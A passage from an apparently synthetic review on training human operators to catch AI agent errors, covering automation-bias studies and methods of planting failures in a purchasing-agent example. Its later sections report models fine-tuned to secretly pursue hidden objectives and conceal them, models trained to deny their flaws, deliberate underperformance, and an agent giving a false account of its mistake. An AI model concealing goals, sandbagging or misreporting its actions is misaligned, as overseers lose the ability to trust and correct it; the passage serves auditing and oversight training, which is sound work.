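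Trainees may instead learn a checking routine. A student must look over the plant regularly when nothing seems wrong to catch a missed alarm, and must open a few particular readings after an alarm to catch a false diagnosis. Practice in one routine gives little practice in the other, whatever the student believes about AFIRA. If so, training should carry over to any failure that the same routine can catch, and a trainer could cover many functions with a few routines. For example, a doctor who had learned to read the patient's record before the AI's version might catch an omitted allergy in a letter as well as in a summary, but would be no better at spotting a wrong calculation.

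The doctor would still have to recognise when a routine applies. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) treats this as a separate problem from remembering the routine, and cites older research showing that people seldom notice unprompted that a rule they know applies to a new case.

More worryingly, trainees may assume that whatever did not fail in training is reliable. Practice on some failures could then make operators check other functions less than if they had never practised. For a general-purpose AI, any course would have to leave out most of the possible failures, so it might do more harm than good. The Berlin data show no such harm, since the two groups checked diagnoses about equally. But AFIRA's diagnoses were flawless in training for both groups, so both may have concluded that they could rely on them. A clearer test would add a group that learned to run the plant without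 practising with AFIRA.

Some evidence suggests that people do not track the reliability of each part of a system separately. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye-tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment, although the sensible strategy would have been to watch the least reliable one most. They also detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people trust or distrust such a system as a whole by default.

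The two results conflict less than they seem to. The displays differed in how often they failed, whereas the Berlin trainees saw one function fail and the other work perfectly, and an experimenter told them about the misses. People may distinguish between functions only when the difference is that stark. How noticeable an error is may also matter. In the three experiments of *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2006), a dissertation on false alarms and misses, automation errors had non-selective effects on operators' behaviour, but these effects disappeared when the errors were less noticeable. A dramatic failure might therefore teach a broader lesson than a subtle one, though perhaps only by making people suspicious of everything.

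Researchers disagree about how closely omission and commission errors are related. Bahner and colleagues conclude that they are independent, partly because students who made one were no more likely to make the other. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, likewise link missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by contrast, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping. Bahner and colleagues' 23 students are too few to establish independence, and even if complacency and automation bias share a cause in attention, people could still learn different checks for different failures.

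### Misses, false alarms and wrong diagnoses

If lessons apply only to the kind of failure practiced, it matters which kinds people find hardest to notice. Foroughi and colleagues' participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and detected fewer failures when their workload was high. The breast-screening readers showed a similar weakness, probably because a false alarm, unlike a miss, shows the operator where to look.

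In the 45-person experiment, however, automation bias led to many more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. A misdiagnosis is harder to dismiss than a false alarm because there really is a fault and the system's diagnosis is plausible. An exercise of mostly false alarms would therefore give operators practice on errors they already handle comparatively well.

### How the lesson might fade

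Operators can forget their training during a long break. They can also lose its benefit while working every day, if they see a run of correct outputs and conclude that the failures no longer matter.

The best evidence on forgetting comes from an early version of the same spacecraft simulation. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people to manage faults without a diagnostic aid. Some learned precise procedures, while others learned how the parts of the system worked together. Eight months later, 17 of them returned for another test, with no practice in between except a three-minute warm-up.

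Overall, the share of time that key readings spent outside their safe limits fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, mainly because people coped better with the hardest faults. Oddly, they did worse only on the faults they had practised in training, where the share rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. First diagnoses were wrong slightly more often (18.2%, up from 13.1%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The people who had learned procedures took about 40 seconds longer to identify a fault than before, while those who had learned how the system worked were almost as fast as before.

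This result is encouraging for one part of an operator's job, finding the right answer after rejecting an AI's wrong one. It also gives trainers some reason to explain why a system fails as well as which buttons to press. But the participants had no aid to over-rely on, so the experiment cannot show whether a habit of checking an aid lasts eight months. Sauer and colleagues also warn that with only 17 participants they could easily have missed a real decline.

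Trattner's theory includes a simple formula for the effect of good experience. It concerns people who judge claims with an AI assistant and then learn the right answer:

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect, and κ is the weight they give that figure, measured in verdicts from the assistant. The person has seen n verdicts, of which m were right. Suppose a trainer says that an assistant is 80% reliable, and an operator gives this as much weight as ten verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, the operator's estimate will be 93%, and after 100 it will be 98%. An operator who sees 20 outputs a day could reach 98% in a working week. In the model, people check less as this estimate rises, unless the task forces them to.

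The students in Reichenbach's experiment did better than this, because they kept checking while their trust recovered, but only over two hours.

According to Trattner, what people retain depends mainly on the checks they make. Each check strengthens their memory of the rule involved, and that memory fades more slowly when practice is spaced out than when it is done in one sitting. Trattner simulated three weekly practice sessions followed by a test without the assistant 90 days later. Simulated people who had practised with an erring assistant scored a median of 3.6 percentage points higher than those whose assistant was always right. Practising on a task that nobody could complete without checking the evidence raised scores by 5.8 points, even when the assistant never erred. Neither kind of practice helped with rules that people had not practised, but Trattner had built that assumption into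 the model.

The simulations only derive the theory's predictions, so they are not evidence that people learn this way. They also model people making judgements without an AI rather than supervising one. If the theory is right, planted errors are useful mainly because they make people check, and a trainer could get a similar benefit from exercises that require a check every time.

### The missing tests with current AI

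No published experiment appears to have trained operators on planted errors in a current AI system and tested them weeks later on a different kind of error. Trattner (October 2026) concludes that existing research does not yet establish how doubts about an assistant's reliability lead to lasting gains on particular rules. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies experiments with AI errors by whether they examined scepticism, verification or reliance, but has no category for how long an effect lasted.

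In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) induced errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's attempts to generate diagrams, on either easier or harder tasks. The 577 participants used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People may respond to the number of errors without considering that a failure on an easy diagram suggests the AI will struggle with hard ones too. If so, a debriefing would need to explain what each error implies about the system. However, the experiment measured how much people used the AI, not whether they caught its mistakes.

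The closest thing to a retention test is Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, on teaching people how simulated robots behave. One group saw wrong routes for a robot, such as a shortcut through mud that it would avoid, and had to explain each error and correct the route. A second group predicted the robot's route and explained their reasoning, and a third only made predictions. Of 39 participants, 30 returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The first two groups had improved slightly and the third had got worse, which Narayan takes as a sign of better retention. But the differences were far from statistically significant, with only eight to 12 people left in each group. The wrong routes also came from earlier learners' misconceptions about the robot, so the exercise taught people how it behaves when it works properly.

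Narayan had good reason to test people twice. The thesis describes a classroom study of decimals in which pupils who corrected wrong answers did better on a later test than pupils who solved the problems in the ordinary way. Narayan notes that such benefits often do not appear in immediate tests, so a trainer who tests operators only on the day of the exercise could miss a delayed benefit as well as a later decline.

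## How are the failures produced?

The Berlin researchers could make AFIRA misdiagnose a fault whenever they liked, because they controlled the whole simulation. A trainer whose operators supervise a commercial AI system has less control, but can still produce a chosen failure by intervening at any of several points in the system, from the text on the operator's screen to the model itself.

An invented example shows how the methods differ. An AI agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) prepares purchase orders for a ventilation installer. When warehouse staff ask for 400 air filters, the agent looks up the supplier's price list and drafts an order, which a human buyer must approve, correct or reject. The supplier sells the filters in boxes of ten at €30 a box, so the order should be for 40 boxes, costing €1,200, but the agent drafts one for 400 boxes, costing €12,000.

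Real agents make mistakes like this. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on office tasks, lists unit confusion among its error types. An agent that runs a small café in Stockholm ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026).

The table compares six ways to produce the order for 400 boxes, sorted roughly by how deep they reach into the system. The ratings are approximate.

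| Method | What the trainer changes | How natural the failure looks | What the trainer knows about the cause | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the output | The finished order | Convincing one at a time, but a set may be too tidy | Everything | Low |
| Scripting a simulated AI | All of the agent's behaviour | Convincing until a trainee departs from the script | Everything | Moderate, and higher the more freedom trainees have |
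| Altering the input | The request that the agent receives | Natural, because a real AI makes the mistake | What changed, but not why the AI misread it | Moderate, because of repeated runs |
| Misconfiguring a tool | The data or settings that the agent relies on | Natural, and often invisible in the order itself | What changed, and usually how the error followed | High at first, then low for each new case |
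| Replaying a real failure | Nothing | Completely natural | Often only a guess | Low if good logs exist |
| Training in a flaw | The model | Natural, even in free conversation | The training examples, but not exactly what the model learned from them | Highest |

### Editing the output

The simplest method is for the trainer to insert an error by hand, which doesn't require a working AI. For example, the trainer takes a correct order, changes 40 boxes to 400, saves both versions and puts the wrong one among a batch of correct orders. The buyer sees an ordinary order with one wrong number. The trainer can vary the size of the error, its position and the number of correct orders around it.

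The edit has to be consistent. If the total still reads €1,200, the buyer can catch the error without checking the request or the price list, and will learn to spot careless editing instead of a faulty agent. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions from a database, planted an error in the database query, ran the faulty query and had the model rewrite its answer from the wrong results, so that the text and the data agreed.

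A trainer who needs hundreds of errors can have a language model plant them. *Tricky²* (2026) provides a prompt for doing this in computer programs. The prompt instructs the model to insert exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, leave comments and formatting unchanged, and report the bug's type and exact position. That report could serve as the first entry in the trainer's record of the fault.

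Errors planted by a model need to be checked. *FormalRx* (2026) used a model to plant errors in correct translations of mathematical statements into a formal language. Of about 70,000 candidates, roughly a quarter were discarded because they did not compile or failed a check by a second model, which left 52,521. A model that plants errors in purchase orders could make similar mistakes, for example by changing the price as well as the quantity when only the quantity should change.

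An AI can write errors that people mistake for human ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 AI-written faulty programs (84%) for students' work, and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than the students' own. But about two-thirds of the AI's programs had a fault in a condition or a boundary value, whereas the students' mistakes were more varied and 28% fitted none of the named categories. Trainees who practised only on the AI's programs would see mainly textbook mistakes and get little practice with muddled ones.

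Planted errors may also be easier to catch than errors a model makes by itself, though the evidence comes from automatic checkers and may not hold for people. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed chip designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which a language model had made while writing the designs, but only 9 of 504 planted in the same designs. This is probably because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that the model generated to look right. The gap was wider in the database study, where checks stopped every planted error of four kinds and 70–90% of the other kinds, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers.

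Changing 40 to 400 in a correct order is much like changing one symbol in a chip design, because the rest of the order is still right. A buyer who catches nine out of ten edited orders may therefore catch a smaller share of the agent's own mistakes, so a trainer should not use that score to predict how well the buyer will catch them.

The most detailed plan for using this method comes from medicine. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) deals with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to correct. It proposes that medical students hold a simulated consultation with a scribe running and then correct a note in which the teacher has planted omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the consultation). Beginners would look for one type of error at a time, with a reference version to check against.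 Later notes would contain subtler errors, and students would eventually have to find them in real time. The teacher would record the share of errors each student finds and how well the student corrects each type.

Some of these errors are much easier to produce than others. The teacher can plant an omission by deleting a line, and Raka and colleagues cite research in which omissions were the most common error in AI-written notes. They also want students to practise on notes in which every fact is correct but the emphasis is wrong, such as a note that gives a minor complaint more space than the main one. A single edit can't produce this, so an experienced clinician would probably have to rewrite the note.

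Students would also rate their confidence in each review and compare it with the share of errors they had caught. This might teach an overconfident student more than a score alone. But Raka and colleagues have not tested any of these exercises. They call the framework preliminary and list whether such training improves error detection as a question for later studies.

### Scripting a simulated AI

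If the buyer should be able to ask why the agent wants 400 boxes, editing the order is not enough. The trainer can instead write a simulated agent, a program that looks like an AI but follows a script. AFIRA worked this way, as did the medical AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings.

The trainer writes a series of orders, decides which will be wrong, and prepares replies to the questions a buyer is likely to ask. Suppose the ninth of twelve orders is for 400 boxes. When the buyer asks about the quantity, the agent replies that it matches the warehouse's request for 400. The number matches, but the unit does not, so the buyer has to notice that the reply is true but doesn't answer the question. The trainer can vary how confident the agent sounds and whether it backs down when the buyer objects. All trainees get the same exercise, so their results are easy to compare.

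The script can draw on real conversations. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor whose shopping agent bought him 72 eggs. When he asked why, the agent said it had no good answer, then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his list. It withdrew this explanation when he pointed out that the list had no line for eggs. A scripted agent that offered a similar false explanation would teach buyers that an agent can also be wrong about why it made a mistake.

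Trainees can ask things that a script does not cover. A buyer who asks how many filters the company ordered last March will get a stock reply and realise that the system is scripted. Scripts therefore suit systems with few controls. AFIRA's operators could accept or reject a diagnosis, and a program can easily cover both responses. For an agent that takes free text, a trainer could instead give a real language model hidden instructions to treat every box as a single item and defend the result. The model could then answer unexpected questions, but the trainer could no longer be sure what it would write.

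*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a course at Carnegie Mellon University for US Navy personnel who will operate robots. The trainees practise with several AI-powered systems in a simulated environment and learn, among other things, to recognise when a system has failed. The course teaches general AI literacy and does not centre on planted errors.

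Its results suggest how to test people after an exercise. Across two groups of 13 trainees, scores on general AI-literacy tests did not improve, nor did they predict who would do well on practical tasks. Questions about realistic naval situations were a better predictor. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, but a buyer's training should probably end with more purchase orders to check rather than a quiz about AI.

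### Altering the input

In the methods described so far, the trainer creates the AI's mistake. The alternative is to run a real agent on input it is likely to misread. The trainer starts with a request that the agent handles correctly, changes one feature, runs the agent again and keeps the runs in which it fails.

The change can add noise, remove information or present an unfamiliar case. For the filters, the request might arrive as a poor scan in which a smudge covers the word after "400". It might leave out the unit, or the order might go to a new supplier whose price list gives the pack size only in a footnote. The buyer sees the agent's order next to the altered request or the new price list, and can learn which circumstances call for a closer look. The buyer can't learn this from an edited order, because the error in it has no connection with the request.

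The buyer must still be able to work out the right answer. If the trainer changes the request to 4,000 filters, an agent that orders 400 boxes has done what the warehouse asked. The mistake is then the warehouse's, and a buyer who approves the order has not missed an AI failure.

Trainers can also strengthen the changes gradually. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of AI agents under stress, has a light level that swaps synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the requirements. A stronger level adds distracting material, rewords the request and corrects it halfway through the task. A mid-task correction would suit the purchasing agent. For example, the warehouse first asks for 400 boxes of filters, then writes that it meant 400 single filters, and the agent may still order boxes.

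Trainees can also change the inputs themselves. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* (Kelly, Forgie and Walker, 2026) proposes this for medical students. In its example, a student works through a simulated emergency case with an AI that estimates the risk of sepsis. The student enters different vital signs, other illnesses and social circumstances, watches the risk score change, and writes down why they would accept or override it. The student then debriefs with a supervisor.

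A buyer could do the same by requesting the filters individually, by the box and by the pallet. This shows how an AI behaves across many cases, which a single planted error cannot. But the student might never see a failure, or might not recognise one, unless the supervisor has worked out beforehand which combinations produce a bad score. Kelly and colleagues present the exercise as a proposal. They expect the infrastructure to be expensive and suggest that medical schools share it.

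*Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (Hayes, 2026) recommends training radiography students on fault-injected medical images to reinforce the habit of checking. It does not specify the faults, which might include added noise or a swapped left and right marker. The choice matters because a student can see noise at a glance but has to compare the marker with the anatomy to notice a swap.

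When a real AI fails on an altered input, such as a smudged scan, the trainer knows what changed but not why the model misread it. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so the trainer needs to run the original and altered inputs several times each to establish that the change led to the failure. The exercise can also stop working when the supplier updates the model and the new version reads the scan correctly. A trainer can keep varying responses and model updates from disrupting the session by showing a recording of a failed run, but trainees then can't question the agent.

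### Misconfiguring a tool

An agent gets most of its information about a task from its tools, so a trainer can cause a failure by making one tool return something false, without changing the request or the model. In the purchasing case, the trainer changes "box of ten" to "single item" in the company's copy of the price list. The agent reads that the warehouse needs 400 filters and that the supplier sells them singly, so it orders 400 instead of 40.

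This error is harder to find than one in an edited order, which the buyer can catch by comparing the order with the request and the price list. Here all three agree, and only the supplier's own catalogue shows that the filters come in tens. Buyers therefore practise checking the agent's sources rather than its arithmetic, which the edited order covers. They need both exercises if training carries over mainly to failures that the same check can catch, as the experiments on missed alarms and false diagnoses suggest.

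*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that can produce such failures. The software first records an agent doing a task correctly, including every tool response. It then runs the agent again with the recorded responses, except for one that it changes. As long as the agent makes the same requests as before, it receives the recorded responses. Once it departs from the recorded run, its new requests go to the real tools. In a training exercise, the tool that places orders would therefore have to be a dummy, or the agent might place a real order for 4,000 filters.

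The software can inject twelve kinds of fault. Some are obvious to the agent, such as a tool that does not respond, and others are silent, such as out-of-date, contradictory or irrelevant data. Mazumder and Lia tried ten scenarios of each kind on five agents. On average, the agents handled about nine in ten scenarios in which a tool broke down, but fewer than half of those in which it returned bad data. In one scenario, the user wanted India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, even though the year was in the data.

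This makes bad data more useful to a trainer than broken tools. When a tool breaks, an agent usually reports a problem, which warns the operator, whereas out-of-date data leads it to give a confident wrong answer. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and treat the finding as a hypothesis. Stronger agents than the ones they tested may notice more of the bad data.

The same fault can produce different exercises, depending on when, or whether, the agent sees evidence of it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in 1,191 runs of agents that handled shop orders and airline bookings. In one kind of fault, the booking tool reported that it had changed a flight when it had changed nothing. An agent might look up the booking and see the old flight before telling the customer that the change had gone through, or it might look afterwards, or never. In 44 runs,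 an agent relied on the false information and the evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27.

Two buyers given the same altered price list could get quite different tasks, because the agent can act differently from one run to the next. One buyer's record might show the agent opening the supplier's catalogue, with the pack size clearly visible, while the other's might show no sign of it. If only the first buyer caught the error, the reason could be the difference between the runs rather than between the buyers.

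He et al. deal with this by writing a "fault contract" for each fault. It specifies the false statement, the evidence that would refute it and how to reach that evidence. They use a fault only if an agent could find the evidence before acting on the false statement. A trainer could apply the same rule to the operator, and use the altered price list only if the buyer can open the supplier's catalogue before approving the order.

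The buyer also needs a company to work in, with stock, suppliers and past orders. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) shows how much work this takes. Rana and Ivanov built 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used business system, to test AI agents. Each task runs in a separate copy of the software with a fresh database, and an optimisation program calculates the best possible result. Ten practitioners spent a combined total of about 40 hours on interviews and reviews, which yielded 29 types of workflow. Generating all 300 tasks then took about 11 minutes. By comparison, the paper reports that an earlier simulated company with 175 tasks took roughly 3,000 hours to build.

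They also checked their answer key. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the calculated solution received full marks on all of them. A trainer needs the same assurance, because a buyer who rejects a correct order due to a faulty answer key will learn the wrong lesson. However, these checks would not reveal a business rule that the practitioners had left out, since the task and the answer key would both be wrong in the same way.

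Running the agents cost a little over $5 a task for the two leading commercial models in the test when they worked through code. It cost between $16 and $77 when the agents clicked through the screens as a person would. A trainer who wants buyers to watch an agent at work would pay the higher price at least once for each recording.

The agents broke at least one rule in about three-quarters of the trials. A sandbox like this can therefore produce failures without injected faults, and the calculated solution helps the trainer find them. However, the models dated from the spring of 2026, and newer ones probably fail less often. The trainer also could not choose which errors occurred, and might wait a long time for a specific one, such as an order exactly ten times too large.

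Hayes proposes misconfigured AI for radiography courses as well. Students would work in a simulation with predefined faults in the AI's set-up, and would have to notice that something was wrong, question the output and correct it. Teachers would assess their speed and accuracy, and also how well they explained their decisions and matched their trust to the system. In Hayes's example, a CT scanner sets its own parameters, and a radiographer notices that the patient has poor kidney function and reduces the dose of contrast dye. In a misconfigured version, the scanner might lack access to the kidney results.

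Hayes argues for practising on whole workflows because agents leave fewer natural pauses. A tool that suggests one setting gives the radiographer an obvious moment to check it, while an agent may choose the protocol, adjust the settings and fill in the report before anyone looks. The training is meant to put those pauses back. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece without data, and Hayes acknowledges that the effect on how readily people accept AI output without checking it needs direct study. Hayes also founded and runs the company Virtual Medical Coaching and is an associate editor of the journal that published the article, so an independent test would be especially useful.

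### Replaying a real failure

Trainers can reuse a failure that really happened instead of inventing one. Suppose the company's logs show that in March the agent ordered 400 boxes of filters and a buyer approved the order. The trainer removes confidential details, restores that day's stock levels and prices, and shows trainees everything up to the moment of approval. Restoring the old data is essential because today's stock list would show thousands of surplus filters and reveal the mistake.

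No other method is as realistic, and the real bugs in *RTLReviewBench* were the ones that AI reviewers missed more often. But the trainer can vary very little, and may not know why the failure happened. The investor with the 72 eggs had no explanation. An employee of Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, told AP that the strange orders were "likely" due to the limited amount of text the agent can process at once. Once its earlier orders drop out of that window, the agent no longer has any record of them. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody reports having tested it.

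The cause of an error affects what the trainer teaches in the debriefing. An agent might order 400 boxes because it confused units, or because it lost track of earlier orders and placed the same one ten times. A buyer would catch the first error by checking the pack size and the second by checking the order history. The trainer knows which check to teach if the error was planted, but with a real error may have to teach both, or rerun the agent, changing one thing at a time, to see when the error disappears.

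Running a scenario again may not reproduce the failure. When Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of their scenarios with the same recorded tool responses, each agent passed or failed as before. In the simulated shop and airline used by He and colleagues, agents chose their own path and could behave differently on each run. Recorded tool responses seem to make failures more repeatable, but a trainer who needs the error to appear during a session is safer showing a recording of the failed run.

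Replaying a failure also depends on what the organisation saved. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post about the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf of the agent's oddest purchases. The agent had also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The shelf preserves the result of each mistake, but a replay needs the information the agent had when it placed the order.

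Somebody also has to establish the right answer. This is easy for eggs in a café that has no way to cook them, but harder for napkins, where 6,000 is clearly too many but the staff might disagree about the right number. In medicine it can take years, as it did for some of the mammograms in the British screening study.

### Training a flaw into the model

The deepest method changes the model itself. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, or train it further on selected examples, until it has a chosen flaw. Trainees can then give it any question or task, and the flaw will appear in the situations where training has produced it.

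The best-known exercise with such a model took place at Anthropic. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to secretly seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the researchers taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to hide what it had learned.

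Four teams of researchers tried to discover a model's hidden aim, and three succeeded. Those three had access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, but in a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), exchanging messages with models was also not enough to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

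Most operators are in the position of the fourth team. A buyer sees the agent's orders and explanations but not its weights or training data. The buyer's task is easier, though, because catching a bad order does not require finding out why the agent produced it. Marks and colleagues tested whether experts can audit a model for hidden aims. They were not training operators, and the exercise does not show whether the teams became better at supervising an AI.

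Later work has largely replaced the human teams with software. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that people can take part in such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They built 56 flawed models and had an AI investigator examine them. The investigator identified the flaw in about 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. The method in *Diff Mining* compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Applied to a public copy of the Marks model, it picked out words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs.

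*AuditBench* also describes a method that a trainer could follow. Sheshadri and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, and chose 14 flaws, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They taught each flaw in two ways. One used 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the flaw and half ordinary. The other used 40,000 documents that described a fictional model with the flaw. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the flaw when asked, which gave four versions for each flaw. They tested every model on 50 scenarios to confirm that it showed the flaw more strongly than the original model did.

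For the purchasing agent, the trainer might generate 3,000 orders that count each box as a single item and 3,000 ordinary ones. Trainees exploring the flaw might then find that the agent also orders ten times too many gloves and screws, but gets the quantity right for fans, which the supplier sells singly. The trainer could restrict the flaw to new suppliers, or choose whether the agent admits the mistake when a buyer objects.

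The trainer would know what was in the training examples, but not exactly what the model had learned from them. It might have learned to order too much in general, rather than to confuse boxes with single items. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the faults that the original model already had, so an investigator could find a real problem that nobody had planted. In a training exercise, a buyer might correctly reject an order that the trainer's records listed as sound. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that flaws from such narrow training may be easier to detect than flaws that arise by themselves, a doubt that applies to edited outputs too.

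The method is also expensive, because it takes thousands of examples, computing power and an engineer who can fine-tune a model. If the company cannot retrain the model behind its own agent, the trainees will practise on a substitute, whose other behaviour may differ from that of the agent they supervise.

The expense of training a flaw into the agent is hard to justify when the failure is an order ten times too large, because an edited order or an altered price list gives the buyer much the same practice. Training in a flaw is more useful when no single output looks wrong. If the agent favoured one supplier whenever two offers were close, each order would be defensible, and a buyer could discover the preference only by giving the agent many pairs of offers and comparing its choices.

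## How are the failures traced and contained?

Before an exercise starts, the trainer has to write down what will go wrong and make sure that the failure can't spread outside the exercise. Suppose the trainer in the purchasing example has altered the price list, the agent orders 400 boxes of filters instead of 40, and the buyer approves the order. Without notes, nobody could tell a week later whether the buyer had missed a planted error, the agent had made its own mistake, or the supplier had started selling filters singly.

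### The fault record

To settle such questions, the trainer needs a record with seven entries. For the filter order, it might look like this.

| Entry | Filter order |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Fault 17, session of 14 October, ninth order of twelve |
| What the trainer changed | The filters' unit in the training copy of the price list, from "box of ten" to "single item". The price stayed at €30 |
| Trigger | The agent looks up the filters to prepare the order |
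| Time | Price list altered at 08:30; order on the buyer's screen at 10:42 |
| Correct output | 40 boxes for €1,200. Rejecting the order and asking about the pack size is also correct |
| Evidence available to the buyer | The supplier's catalogue, one click from the order, which gives a pack size of ten |
| Deadline for noticing | The moment the buyer approves the order |

The trigger needs its own entry because the trainer may alter the price list hours or days before the agent reads it. Until the agent reads it, the buyer has nothing to notice, so measuring response time from 08:30 would be meaningless. The trainer should also confirm afterwards that the error appeared, because an agent that happens to consult the catalogue may still order the correct 40 boxes, and a buyer who approves that order hasn't missed an error.

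The correct output recorded for a planted error is only as reliable as its source. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave 56 people with clinical training 24 chest X-rays each, with advice supposedly from an AI on whether the lungs had fluid around them. For six of the X-rays, the researchers made the advice wrong by reversing the label from a public dataset. They acknowledge that this advice is wrong only according to the label, since nobody made an independent diagnosis. If a label is mistaken, the planted error is good advice, and a trainee who correctly follows it loses a mark.

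The trainee has to be able to get to the evidence, as in He and colleagues' "fault contracts", and the entry should also describe how easy the evidence is to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when the screen listed an agent's steps at length, with summaries in between. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

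A purchase order has an obvious deadline, because the buyer must approve it before anything happens. If the agent acts without waiting for approval, the deadline is the last moment when stopping it would still prevent the consequence. Bahner and colleagues used this kind of deadline for missed alarms.

The record also has to share a clock with the log of the trainee's actions. Otherwise, the trainer can't tell whether the buyer opened the catalogue before or after approving the order. Han and colleagues flashed a marker on the screen before each X-ray, which let them line up the eye-tracking video with the log of clicks.

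### Four responses to a planted error

By comparing the record with the log, the trainer can sort the buyer's response to the filter order into one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Never looked | The buyer approves the order without opening the catalogue |
| Looked without noticing | The buyer opens the page with the pack size and approves the order without comment |
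| Noticed but deferred to the agent | The buyer asks whether filters come in tens, the agent replies that the price list gives single items, and the buyer approves the order |
| Caught it | The buyer rejects or corrects the order in time and gives the pack size as the reason |

The reason matters because a buyer might reject the order only because it costs €12,000, and then approve the same mistake in an order for cheap screws.

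A log can show which buyers never looked at the evidence if they had to click to see it, as with the readings in the AutoCAMS spacecraft simulation. It is harder to tell buyers who noticed nothing from those who had a doubt and didn't mention it. A trainer could ask the buyer what pack size the catalogue gave, much as Reichenbach and colleagues questioned their students. The question reveals what is being tested, so it belongs after the last planted error of the session.

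The definition of "looking" for a failure matters because some checks may miss it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

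From the logs of messages, tests and edits, the researchers worked out how far participants got in 71 cases.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the program | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
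| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. Under the filter order, they never looked, although in 28 of the 34 cases they had checked something. A trainer who counted any check as looking would conclude that most of them had overlooked the evidence, and would tell them to concentrate harder when they needed to choose a better test. The record prevents this mistake because it includes the specific evidence that would have exposed the error.

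The match with the four outcomes is not perfect. The four participants who recognised a defect without fixing it may have tried and failed, which is different from deferring to the agent. The faulty code was also in the editor throughout, so some participants may have read the faulty line and seen nothing wrong with it, which a log of tests would not record. Classifying people's messages and tests also took judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time. A trainer who uses such classifications to assess people should have a colleague review the doubtful ones.

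Simpler measures are unreliable. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those in which they didn't, but the longer time includes the repair itself. Confidence was no guide either, since participants rated theirs at four or five out of five in 79% of the failures. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI in personnel selection, measured checking by time, clicks and pages visited, and the results did not always match. On one level of the system's data, people who had been told about system errors spent about half as long as the control group (121 seconds against 234) but clicked slightly more often (33 times against 28). Individual figures varied widely, so neither difference should carry much weight, but time alone would have suggested that the people told about errors checked less, and clicks alone that they checked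 more.

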